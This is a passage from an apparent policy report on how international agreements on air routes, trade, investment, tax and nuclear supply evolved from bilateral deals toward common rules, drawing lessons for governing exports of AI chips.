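ICAO has worked on the problem longer than any other body. At its 2003 conference, states recommended that each relax the ownership rule at its own "pace and discretion", as FlightGlobal reported. In 2010 the United States presented a draft convention to remove barriers to foreign investment in airlines, which countries could choose to join. A conference in 2013 called for a common agreement on market access. The EU hoped for global agreements on ownership and routes, but the United States thought the existing system was working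 well, and Indonesia wanted sovereignty to remain the main criterion for designating airlines.

In 2015 ICAO's member states resolved to "actively pursue the continuous liberalization" of air transport. Work on a common agreement had already begun, and in July a pilots' representative called both the drafting process and the content "nothing less than scandalous", according to AIN's *Pilot Group Decries Deregulation Proposal Circulating ICAO* (2015). He complained that only some countries were taking part and that outsiders could not see what they were doing. In September ICAO's panel on air transport regulation set up a working group of 31 members to develop agreements on market access and airline ownership.

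ICAO then scaled back its plans. By 2019 it had decided to stop work on an air cargo agreement and to study the barriers to market access before going further. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2024) reported that experts were still discussing a cargo agreement at a meeting in April 2024, where they also concluded that the draft convention on foreign investment was not feasible in its current form.

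The survey that followed helps to explain why a government might refuse to open routes even if it believes that doing so would help its passengers. ICAO received 117 replies, 115 of them from member states that together account for about 86 percent of the world's air traffic. Of the respondents, 102 expected freer choice of routes to improve their country's connections, and 93 expected it to benefit consumers. But many also worried about their own airlines. A recurrent concern in the comments on traffic rights was that large foreign airlines would take over the profitable routes and drive out smaller domestic ones.

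Brazil and 16 other Latin American states tried again at ICAO's assembly in September and October 2025, proposing a model agreement on ownership. Most governments supported the idea, according to ICAO's *Economic Commission Report* (2026), but most also considered the survey inconclusive about what states wanted. They agreed to collect more data and then explore optional model texts, which governments could use in their own agreements. These texts would not bind anyone, so eight decades after Chicago a common agreement on routes or ownership is still not in prospect.

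### Open skies

Bilateral agreements have nevertheless become much more liberal. In 1992 the United States and the Netherlands signed the first "open skies" agreement, which gave both countries' airlines unlimited use of the first five freedoms. It also included the sixth, the right to carry passengers between two foreign countries through a hub at home. Their airlines could now fly between any Dutch city and any American one as often as they liked.

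The agreement helped the Dutch airline KLM and its American partner Northwest run their transatlantic flights as a joint business. The US government exempted them from its competition law, despite objections from other American airlines. Germany agreed to similar terms in 1996, when Lufthansa was working with United, and France followed in 2001, after Air France formed an alliance with Delta. Truxal believes that the airlines pushed their governments into these changes. The sequence looks much like Baldwin's domino theory, since each new agreement gave competitors abroad a reason to want the same.

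By 2019 the United States had signed more than 125 open skies agreements. They are strong evidence against strict lock-in, because governments gave up restrictive deals once enough of their airlines expected to gain. But open skies agreements that the Netherlands and Chile each sign with the United States do not open routes between those two countries. Most of the agreements also keep the ownership rule, and foreign airlines still cannot fly passengers between two American cities.

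The change has also been uneven. Moulds reports a study by the consultancy InterVISTAS, which found that in 2012 only 33 percent of agreements between the 1,000 pairs of countries with the most passengers were fully liberal. Boeing and several airline and airport associations, which have an interest in more flights, sponsored the study, but the figure is based on the terms of the agreements and so depends less on the consultants' judgement than a forecast would.

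### Europe's single market and Africa's

The EU went further and replaced bilateral rules among its members with three packages of laws, beginning in 1987. The first two relaxed the limits on fares and routes, and the third, from 1993, let any EU airline set its own fares and fly between member states. Since April 1997 an airline from one member state has been able to fly domestic routes in another. An EU airline must still be majority-owned by member states or their nationals, but these can be any member states, so a French company can own a German airline.

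In November 2002 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that eight member states had broken EU law through their separate air services agreements with the United States. The agreements' ownership clauses let the United States refuse a German airline with French owners, although EU law entitled those owners to set up business in Germany on equal terms with Germans. The court also found that most of the eight had negotiated on subjects that only the EU could handle, such as foreign airlines' fares on routes within the EU.

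The member states then authorised the European Commission to negotiate with Washington for all of them. The resulting agreement, signed in 2007, replaced Bermuda II the following year. It let airlines fly to the United States from any member state but kept limits on ownership from outside the EU and the United States. Common European rules grew out of bilateral ones, but this required a court whose judgments bound the governments, and no court has similar power over air routes worldwide.

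The single market is also closed to outsiders. After Britain left the EU, its airlines lost the right to fly between two EU countries. An EU regulation of 2019 offered them only the first four freedoms and prohibited member states from granting more on their own. The later trade agreement between Britain and the EU provides the same four freedoms.

African governments have tried to build something similar with much less success. In 1988 they declared that they would integrate their airlines within eight years. In 1999, at Yamoussoukro in Ivory Coast, their ministers agreed on a decision that gave African airlines the first five freedoms across the continent and removed limits on the number of flights. Implementation was so slow that the African Union relaunched the project in 2018 as the Single African Air Transport Market, which had 23 members at first and 34 by 2022. In 2025 the African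 Civil Aviation Commission was still asking ICAO's assembly for help in filling gaps in its members' capacity to carry out the project.

Many African airlines belonged to governments that expected to lose money if they let competitors in. Moulds cites the aviation specialist Charles Schlumberger's estimate that about a third of the parties would be unwilling to apply the Yamoussoukro decision at all. Some governments preferred to open their routes to countries outside Africa rather than to each other. The African experience suggests that signing common terms achieves little if governments still want to protect their airlines and no institution can overrule them.

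Southeast Asia has had a milder version of this problem. All ten states then in ASEAN, the regional association, ratified an agreement on the third, fourth and fifth freedoms, but they missed their 2015 target for a single market. They too have no regional body with powers like the EU's.

### What liberal terms do for passengers

The economists Roberta Piermartini and Linda Rousová estimated how much restrictive agreements reduce air traffic in a 2008 WTO working paper, which they revised and published as a journal article in 2013. The working paper, as Moulds summarises it, covers 184 countries and about 2,300 country pairs. It uses a gravity model, which predicts the traffic between two countries from features such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. This let the economists check whether countries with more liberal agreements had more passengers than these features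 would suggest.

They compared an agreement more liberal than a quarter of the others with one more liberal than three quarters. Moving from the first to the second would increase passenger traffic by about 30 percent between countries with a direct air service. For example, if a million people a year fly between two countries under the more restrictive agreement, about 300,000 more would fly under the more liberal one.

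The direction of cause and effect is less certain. Two governments may liberalise because many people already want to fly between their countries, and a gravity model cannot fully rule this out. But the European and American experience suggests that liberal terms increase traffic, so at least part of the effect is probably real, and the bilateral system has probably left travellers considerably worse off. Governments have still had reasons to keep it. Their position often depends on which airlines would lose business, which the result does not show because it measures only passengers.

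### Common safety rules and bilateral routes

The division that began in Chicago has lasted. According to ICAO's survey report, common standards under the Chicago Convention regulate safety and security, while states rely on air service agreements for commercial matters. Every government benefits when foreign pilots follow the same procedures as its own, but a route is usually worth more to an airline if fewer competitors can fly it.

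Common safety rules made the bilateral system for air routes easier to run, although they did not lead to common rules on routes. Two governments negotiating over routes do not have to invent their own standards for aircraft and crews, and many newer agreements let either side refuse an airline that fails to meet the international standards. Safety and route rights are still separate, so a government can accept that a foreign airline's aircraft are safe and refuse the airline because of who owns it. AI has no equivalent set of accepted technical standards yet, so it is uncertain whether governments could separate safety rules from access rules in the same way.

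## Trade, investment and tax treaties

Trade agreements developed in the opposite order to air services agreements. Governments adopted a common rule on tariffs in 1947 and made most of their separate deals later, as exceptions to it. Foreign investment is more like aviation, with thousands of bilateral treaties and no common treaty. Tax treaties were similar until 2017, when governments signed an agreement that let them change many old treaties at once.

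### The exception in trade law

The most-favoured-nation rule in GATT normally stops two countries from dropping tariffs only on each other's goods. Article XXIV lets them do so if they form a free-trade area or a customs union. In a free-trade area, each member sets its own tariffs on goods from outside. In a customs union, all members charge the same tariffs on those goods. Economists call both kinds preferential agreements. The general tariff is what a country charges WTO members with which it has no such agreement.

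The members of a preferential agreement must remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" between them, so they cannot favour each other on only a few products. They also may not raise their barriers against outsiders when they make the agreement.

Governments have not taken the first of these conditions very seriously. Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, call Article XXIV perhaps the least enforced article of GATT and observe that most agreements leave some tariffs in place. The Enabling Clause of 1979 also allows developing countries to exchange partial tariff cuts. Mercosur, the customs union of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, began under it. The same clause lets rich countries charge poorer ones lower tariffs without equivalent cuts in return.

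The WTO counted over 250 regional trade agreements in 2008 and more than 370 by 2025. But it estimated in 2025 that about 72 percent of world goods trade still took place on common most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80 percent before that year's American tariff increases.

### The Doha round

WTO members began the Doha round of trade talks in November 2001. They negotiated on farm subsidies, tariffs, services and other subjects as a single package, so no part was final until everyone accepted all of it. The talks broke down in Cancún in 2003 and again in Geneva in 2008, where the immediate dispute was over how easily India and other developing countries could raise tariffs against a surge of farm imports. In 2015 ministers in Nairobi could not agree whether to reaffirm the round's mandate. WTO members have completed smaller agreements since 2001, including those on customs procedures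 and fishing subsidies, but they have not agreed on a general round of tariff cuts since 1994.

Preferential agreements were probably not the main reason for this, since the hardest disputes were about farming and how much large developing economies should open their markets. But existing preferences did hinder the talks. If an exporter pays no tariff while its competitors pay 10 percent, cutting the general tariff to 4 percent reduces its advantage from 10 percentage points to 4. Limão (2006) writes in *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block for Multilateral Liberalization?* that opposition from countries facing this loss nearly caused the talks to collapse in 2004. The International Monetary Fund created a special lending programme to reassure them.

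### Did preferences slow general tariff cuts?

A country that grants tariff preferences may also want to protect their value. The United States gave Andean countries lower tariffs to secure their help against drug production, and in 2005 it withdrew Côte d'Ivoire's preferences for not complying with a UN ceasefire resolution. Each cut in the general American tariff reduces the reward the United States can offer for such cooperation and weakens its threat to withdraw it.

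Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, tested whether this affected American policy, using detailed data on US tariffs before and after the Uruguay Round of GATT negotiations, which ended in 1994. He compared tariffs on goods that preferential partners sold to the United States with tariffs on goods that they did not. A general change in American attitudes to trade would have affected both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them.

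The difference could also reflect reverse causation, if partners sought preferences on the goods where they expected the smallest general tariff cuts. Limão addressed this by using data on whether a partner had already exported a product before the tariffs changed, which did not depend on the preference. He estimated that the United States would have cut its general tariffs by about twice as much without its preferential agreements.

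Limão's study of agreements with non-trade aims looked at specific tariffs, which are fixed amounts per unit, such as cents per kilogram. He found that the general US tariff on goods affected by these agreements was on average 33 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Karacaovali and Limão (2008) found a similar effect in the European Union for goods that its partners could sell there duty-free. These comparisons are fairly convincing about the goods concerned, but it is hard to tell from them whether negotiators made up for the smaller cuts with larger ones on other goods.

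Estevadeordal and his co-authors reached the opposite conclusion for Latin America. They had tariff data for ten countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001, when governments in the region were signing many preferential agreements. In simplified form, they estimated:

change in the general tariff = *β* × change in the preferential tariff a year earlier + other influences

If *β* is positive, countries tend to lower their general tariffs after lowering their preferential ones. If it is negative, they raise their general tariffs or cut them by less. In free-trade areas, *β* was a little over 0.2. A country that cut its tariff on a partner's goods from the data's average of 15 percent to zero would therefore tend to cut its general tariff by more than 3 percentage points afterwards.

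The likely reason is that preferences can make a country buy from a supplier whose price before tariffs is higher. Suppose a machine costs $100 from an outside country and $110 from a preferential partner. With a 15 percent tariff on the outsider and none on the partner, buyers choose the partner's machine because the outsider's costs them $115. They save $5 compared with what they paid before the preference, but their government loses $15 in tariff revenue, so the country is $10 worse off. If the government cuts the general tariff to 8 percent, the outsider's machine costs $108 and buyers switch back.

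Estevadeordal and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that enthusiasm for free trade had simply lowered both preferential and general tariffs. If so, general tariffs should have fallen in customs unions too, but they found no clear effect there. They also found larger cuts where the partners had been important suppliers, which fits the theory because the importing country then loses more revenue to them.

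When the economist Pramila Crivelli repeated the analysis and allowed for changes that affected a whole industry across countries in a given year, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect remained for goods with above-average initial tariffs, where each percentage point of preference was associated with a fall of about 0.18 percentage points in the general tariff.

Starting tariff levels probably best explain the two sets of results. When a country has high general tariffs, preferences can divert a lot of trade to expensive suppliers, and the government gains by lowering tariffs on non-partners too. A country with low general tariffs loses little from this diversion, but any further cut quickly shrinks the advantage it can offer its partners. Before the Uruguay round, general tariffs averaged about 7 percent in the United States and 8 percent in the EU. They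 were about 12 percent in Canada, where similar research found no clear sign that most preferences had slowed tariff cuts.

The purpose of the preferences may also matter. Latin American governments mostly exchanged tariff cuts for tariff cuts, whereas the United States often wanted something unrelated to trade in return. But this can only be part of the explanation, because Limão found a similar effect for NAFTA (the former trade agreement with Canada and Mexico) and for preferences to developing countries. The studies also measured different decisions. The American and European cuts came from a worldwide negotiation, while the Latin American governments could change their tariffs on their own.

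Even in Latin America the evidence is mixed. The economist Patricia Tovar found that El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua had higher tariffs on outsiders between 2005 and 2009 because of the preferences they had given the United States. General tariffs can also influence preferential ones. Fugazza and Robert-Nicoud (2010) found that the United States most often gave its partners duty-free access for the goods on which it had already cut general tariffs most.

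Economists who have reviewed this research disagree on how worried to be about preferential trade agreements. Freund and Ornelas (2009), in *Regional Trade Agreements*, saw no sign that liberalisation towards non-members had stalled, but they thought nobody had properly tested whether preferential agreements undermine the multilateral system. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) concluded that the WTO deserves strong support and that preferential agreements call for more caution.

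American chip deals look more like American trade preferences than like Latin American ones, since the United States also used the UAE's licence exemption to reward security cooperation. If it relaxed the rules for everyone, it would have less to offer the next partner. It also does not face the pressure that led Latin American governments to open up to outsiders, because it sells chips to its partners and loses no tariff revenue by favouring them.

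### Why the common investment treaty failed

A bilateral investment treaty protects companies from one country that invest in the other. The host country typically promises to treat them fairly, to compensate them if it takes their property, and to let them move their profits abroad. Most treaties also provide for investor–state arbitration, which lets a company bring a claim against the host government before a panel of private arbitrators, usually three, instead of in the national courts.

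Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel, 2019) puts the total at more than 3,000 investment agreements, including trade agreements with investment chapters.

In 1995 the members of the OECD began negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. They wanted high standards of protection, open access for foreign investors and binding arbitration. They planned to finish in 1997 and invite developing countries to join later, although those countries had no vote in the talks.

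The members soon disagreed about what the agreement should leave out. France and Canada wanted to protect their film and publishing industries, and European governments objected to American sanctions on foreign companies that did business in Cuba. The lists of national exceptions grew to hundreds of pages. Business groups lost interest as the agreement no longer promised much new access.

Campaigners published a leaked draft in 1997, and hundreds of organisations opposed it, mainly because they feared foreign companies would use arbitration to challenge environmental and labour laws. A case under NAFTA made this fear more believable. Ethyl, an American chemical company, had claimed compensation because Canada banned imports of its petrol additive, and in July 1998 Canada lifted the ban and paid the company $13 million. France withdrew from the OECD talks that October, and the other countries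 abandoned them in December.

Disagreements among OECD members contributed more to the failure than bilateral treaties did. But the treaties made failure easier to accept, because companies already had treaty protection in many developing countries, where they needed it most. Governments kept signing bilateral treaties afterwards. WTO members considered including investment in the Doha round but dropped it in 2004, when many developing countries opposed it.

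Some of the bilateral treaties contain their own most-favoured-nation clauses, which may let investors from one country claim terms granted to another. In 2000 a tribunal allowed Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine investor in Spain, to use an easier route to arbitration that Spain had offered in its treaty with Chile but not in its treaty with Argentina. Tribunals have since disagreed about how far investors can borrow terms in this way, so a government cannot be sure that a concession to one country will apply only to that country.

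### The UN talks on arbitration

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has been discussing reform of investor–state arbitration since 2017. The EU and Canada want a permanent court with full-time judges and a right of appeal. The United States and Japan have preferred to improve the present system. Critics complain that different panels interpret similar clauses differently, that cases are expensive, and that a lawyer may act as an arbitrator in one case and represent a client in another.

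The talks have produced results mostly on less controversial matters. UNCITRAL adopted codes of conduct for arbitrators and judges in 2023, and in 2024 it approved in principle the statute of an advisory centre that would help poorer countries defend themselves. At the end of 2025 delegates were still working on drafts for a permanent court. Their mandate covers only how investors and governments settle disputes, so even a successful court would have to apply thousands of treaties with different promises.

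Countries could also decline to use the new procedures for their older treaties. This happened with a 2014 UN convention that opens arbitration under such treaties to public view. Ten years later, only about ten states had joined it.

### When governments renegotiate

Governments can also change their treaties one at a time. In *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) tracked 2,043 bilateral investment treaties that came into force between 1962 and 2007, following them until 2010. They found 177 renegotiations, of which about 60 percent replaced the whole treaty and the rest amended it. In an average year, governments renegotiated only about 6 in every 1,000 treaties.

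Haftel and Thompson thought that governments had often signed without knowing what the treaties would require of them. Many developing countries were in a hurry to attract investors in the 1990s, and the treaties used broad language that arbitrators interpreted only later. Governments would then learn what they had promised when they faced an arbitration claim. Using three statistical methods, Haftel and Thompson found that governments were more likely to renegotiate after they had been involved in more arbitration cases.

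For example, European mining investors brought a claim against South Africa over its policy of black economic empowerment, which aims to increase black South Africans' share of the economy. The parties settled, but the claim led the government to reconsider all its investment treaties.

Experience with arbitration does not always make governments want weaker treaties. China gave investors stronger rights in its later treaties because its own companies were investing more abroad, and Germany added arbitration to several old treaties that lacked it. Renegotiation is therefore a poor measure of how many governments have turned against the system.

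A government that regrets a treaty still has to persuade its partner to change it. Huikuri finds that weaker states are better able to renegotiate or end investment treaties when their bargaining power relative to the partner's has changed. This complements the argument about learning, since a government may recognize its mistake years before it can correct it.

Renegotiation is also slow. In Haftel and Thompson's data, renegotiations peaked at 22 a year, in both 2009 and 2010. At that rate, governments would need over 90 years to renegotiate all 2,043 treaties.

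### Survival clauses

A government can end an investment treaty, but most of these treaties contain a survival clause, which protects existing investments for a further period, usually 10 to 20 years. If a country ended a treaty in 2026 and the clause lasted 15 years, a foreign company that had built a factory there in 2020 could still start a case in 2041, but one that built a factory in 2027 would have no protection under the treaty. The clause gives investors time to recover their money, but a new government may remain bound by its predecessors' promises for several elections.

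Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement, at the start of 2016, but the treaty's 20-year survival clause still exposed it to claims from investors. Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a case the following year because Italy had refused it permission to produce oil off the Adriatic coast. In 2022 arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with the tribunal's membership.

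The parties to a treaty can agree to cancel its survival clause along with the rest. In 2020, 23 EU member states signed a single agreement that ended about 125 investment treaties between them and cancelled their survival clauses. They did so after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that arbitration under one such treaty was incompatible with EU law. As in aviation, a binding court ruling had made the old arrangements hard to keep.

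The American chip deals are not known to give buyers similar protection, so they bind their parties much less than investment treaties do, at least legally.

### How one instrument changes many tax treaties

Governments have signed more than 3,000 bilateral tax treaties, mainly to prevent two countries from fully taxing the same income. The treaties limit, for example, how much tax a country can charge on dividends that a local company pays to a foreign owner. Most follow model texts from the OECD or the UN, so they share much of their wording.

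Companies learned to exploit the differences between tax treaties. Suppose Kenya taxed dividends sent abroad at 15 percent, but only at 5 percent if they went to a treaty partner. An investor from a third country could then set up a company in the partner country that did no real business there, and collect the dividends through it. If governments had fixed each treaty separately, companies could have switched to the ones that still allowed this.

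About 100 countries and territories therefore negotiated a single multilateral instrument, and 68 signed it in June 2017. It works as follows:

1. Each signatory lists the bilateral tax treaties that it wants the instrument to change.
2. The OECD, which keeps the lists, matches them. The instrument affects a treaty only if both parties have listed it.
3. Each signatory accepts a minimum standard against abuse and on settling disputes. For abuse, nearly all of them use a test that refuses a treaty benefit if getting it was one of the main purposes of an arrangement, unless the benefit fits the treaty's aims.
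4. Each signatory can enter reservations against most of the other rules. A reservation normally applies to all its listed treaties and in both directions, so its partners do not have to apply the rule either.
5. Some rules, such as compulsory arbitration of tax disputes, apply only if both parties choose them.
6. The changes take effect after both parties have ratified the instrument and a waiting period has passed. The old treaty stays in force, and the two governments read it together with the new rules.

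In the following example, three countries all accept the anti-abuse test. One optional rule would let a country tax a foreign company that sells there through a local agent, but Country C has entered a reservation against it.

| Treaty | Which countries list it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | The anti-abuse test and the agent rule apply |
| B and C | Both | Only the anti-abuse test applies |
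| A and C | Only A | Nothing |

More than 100 countries and territories have now signed the instrument. By early 2024, over 80 had ratified it, and it had changed about 1,200 tax treaties. Several hundred more will change if the remaining signatories ratify it. Governments had therefore changed more tax treaties in less than seven years than investment treaties in the quarter-century that Haftel and Thompson studied.

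The instrument is also hard to undo. A party can later add treaties to its list or withdraw a reservation, but in general it cannot add new reservations after ratifying. If it leaves the instrument, the changes already made to its treaties remain.

A country can still protect a valuable treaty by leaving it off the list. India listed its treaty with Mauritius, through which investors had long sent money to India to avoid tax, but Mauritius did not list it. The two governments signed a separate protocol in 2024 to add the anti-abuse test. The United States has not signed the instrument, so its tax treaties have not changed as a result.

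Governments could agree on the instrument partly because they had similar treaties and were all contending with companies that avoided tax. Each could also keep much of what it wanted from its earlier treaties. Countries that wanted to coordinate the use of AI chips could adopt this method, but they would first need bilateral agreements with comparable clauses.

### Disputes over who may tax

Governments have had much more trouble with reforms that would move tax revenue from one country to another. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office or factory. An internet company can therefore earn a lot from customers in a country and pay little or no profit tax there.

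In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a plan, negotiated through the OECD, to let customers' countries tax a share of these profits. It would apply to multinationals with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent. Customers' countries could tax a quarter of the profit beyond that margin. If a company had revenue of €50 billion and a profit of €10 billion, the first €5 billion of profit would be outside the plan, and those countries would share the right to tax €1.25 billion of the rest.

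The plan would override the fixed-base rule in existing treaties, so it needed a new multilateral convention. Negotiators published a text in 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. At least 30 countries would have to ratify it, including the home countries of at least 60 percent of the companies affected. So many of these companies are American that the convention cannot take effect without the United States. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States.

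The deal's other half, a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals, has done better because countries can introduce it through their own laws, and dozens have. But the United States, the most powerful participant, objected to foreign governments collecting this tax on American companies' profits. In January 2026 the countries in the OECD talks agreed to keep the tax but exempt groups with American parent companies from its main rules.

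Some governments had meanwhile introduced taxes on internet companies' revenue and designed them to fall outside the treaty rules on profits. The United States has opposed these taxes through separate trade negotiations. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

African governments, which had long complained that rich countries dominated the OECD's work, led a move to negotiate instead at the UN, where they have more votes. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved terms for a UN tax convention by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The United States, Britain and Japan voted against. In 2027 the negotiators are supposed to finish the convention and two protocols, one of them on taxing cross-border services. The United States walked out at the first meeting in February 2025 and invited others to follow.

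Other countries can adopt a convention without American support, but it would not release them from their existing treaties with the United States. A country that has promised not to tax American companies' profits unless the companies have a fixed base there would still need American consent to change that promise. Otherwise, it would have to end the treaty and lose its other benefits.

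## Nuclear technology and pandemic vaccines

Only a few countries could supply nuclear technology in the 1950s or Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, whereas almost every country has goods to sell and income to tax. Buyers were in a hurry, much as buyers of advanced chips are now. Nuclear suppliers started with bilateral agreements and agreed on common conditions for them over about twenty years. Governments set up a common scheme for vaccines early in the pandemic, but the richer ones mostly bought their doses outside it.

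### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control them. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

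The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before any system of control began, and refused to give up its veto. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, ten members supported the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Among them, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to the growing Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. This seems right, because the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to make a bomb while Soviet scientists would have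 had to stop trying to build one. As with air routes at Chicago, bilateral deals cannot explain the failure, because the United States had not yet agreed to supply civilian nuclear technology to any country.

### The American agreements of the 1950s

In August 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear technology with other countries, even Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. The ban did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 or Britain from testing one in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course with his "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposing an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

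Governments took almost four years to set up the agency. In the meantime, Congress permitted bilateral cooperation, and the United States signed agreements with Turkey in 1955 and with dozens of other countries by the end of the decade. A typical early agreement let the partner lease up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, for a research reactor. The United States supplied it in a mixture too weak for a bomb. In return, the partner promised to use the uranium only for peaceful purposes, keep records and let American officials check.

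Lawyers call US civil nuclear cooperation agreements "123 agreements", after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation* explains that American companies can export nuclear equipment, fuel and services to a partner once an agreement is in place. A 123 agreement is rather like the American framework with the UAE on chips, in that it makes exports possible but does not guarantee any particular sale.

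### How inspections passed to an international agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. If its inspectors find that a country has broken the rules, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

The agency's statute let it take over inspections under a bilateral agreement if the two countries asked. Few countries asked at first. The agency had no detailed inspection rules until 1961, and the Soviet Union and India opposed giving it strong powers. The Soviet Union changed its position in 1963, and that year the United States and Japan agreed to transfer their inspections to the agency.

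The transfer left the bilateral agreement in force, including Japan's promise of peaceful use. The two governments gave the agency a list of the equipment and material that the United States had supplied, and the agency inspected those items. The United States suspended its own right to inspect but would regain it if the agency stopped inspecting. By the early 1970s, the United States had made similar arrangements with most of its partners. The main exception was the European Community, which had its own inspectors.

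Both sides had good reasons to agree. A country with American, Canadian and British equipment would otherwise have had to admit three sets of inspectors, each from a country whose companies might compete with its own. The United States saved money, and other governments were more likely to trust the agency's findings than an American report on an American ally. Neither side gave up much, since recipients kept their reactors and fuel and the United States could still choose whom to supply.

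American nuclear cooperation agreements are probably the best historical example of bilateral deals preparing the way for common rules. Their inspection clauses were similar, which made inspections easy to transfer, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to take them over. The American chip deals have neither advantage so far, since their published terms contain little about inspection and no international body inspects data centres.

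### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The transferred inspections covered only what a particular supplier had sold, so a country could still build its own reactor without inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, closed this gap for its members. All of them except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. Members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect the material involved. In return, the treaty provides for help with peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament.

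Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

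Countries have still needed separate deals alongside the treaty. After an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program after negotiating with six countries, including the United States. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran initially kept to the deal after the United States withdrew in 2018, but complied less as American sanctions became tougher. The IAEA could not keep the United States in the deal, although it could report Iran's activities to other governments.

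### Why suppliers wanted common conditions

By the 1970s a buyer could often get nuclear technology from one supplier after another had refused to sell it. The United States would not sell Brazil the technology for enrichment, which increases the share of uranium-235 in uranium, or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce material for a bomb. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with both, along with up to eight reactors. France planned to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. If only one supplier insisted on strict conditions, it could lose the order without stopping the technology from spreading.

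An example with invented numbers can show when suppliers will keep to common conditions. Suppose two suppliers compete for reactor orders worth 10. If they offer the same terms, each can expect half the orders, worth 5. If at least one of them sells enrichment technology along with the reactors, each supplier suffers harm equivalent to 6 from the resulting danger.

| Terms offered | Supplier A | Supplier B |
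|---|---|---|
| Both sell enrichment technology | −1 | −1 |
| Only A refuses to sell it | −6 | 4 |
| Both refuse to sell it | 5 | 5 |

A does better by making the same choice as B, whether that is to sell the technology or to refuse. If B refuses, selling would give A only 4, so each supplier mainly needs to be confident that the other will refuse. If the danger lowered each supplier's payoff by only 3, A could get 7 by selling alone, and the agreement would need some kind of enforcement. Suppliers therefore find it easier to keep common conditions when they are more afraid of misuse.

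In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In response, seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year. The group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published guidelines in 1978 listing goods to be exported only to buyers that accepted IAEA inspections. The guidelines also called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

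The group now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export licences. France, a major supplier, took part from the beginning, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. But the members did not agree to require most buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities until 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme.

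Buyers had no say in the guidelines, and many developing countries regarded the group as a cartel. The guidelines set minimum conditions for supply but do not guarantee anyone a reactor or fuel. Governments still negotiate supply mostly bilaterally.

### The exception for India

The 1992 rule prevented members of the group from selling India reactors or fuel, with few exceptions, because India had nuclear weapons and did not allow inspections of all its facilities. In July 2005 the United States offered to change this. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors.

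American law required a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group before the United States' nuclear deal with India could go ahead. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that objected. They gave way under strong American pressure, and the group granted the waiver on 6 September 2008. The waiver applied to every supplier, and France signed its own nuclear agreement with India that month, before the United States had completed its deal.

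Pakistan wanted similar treatment, but the United States refused. China then built more reactors there and argued that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. Other members doubted this but could not stop the construction.

The waiver weakened the rule and showed how much influence a powerful member had over it. But the United States had to persuade 44 other governments, and India had to accept some inspections in return. By contrast, the United States can make exceptions to its chip rules without any other country's consent.

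### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

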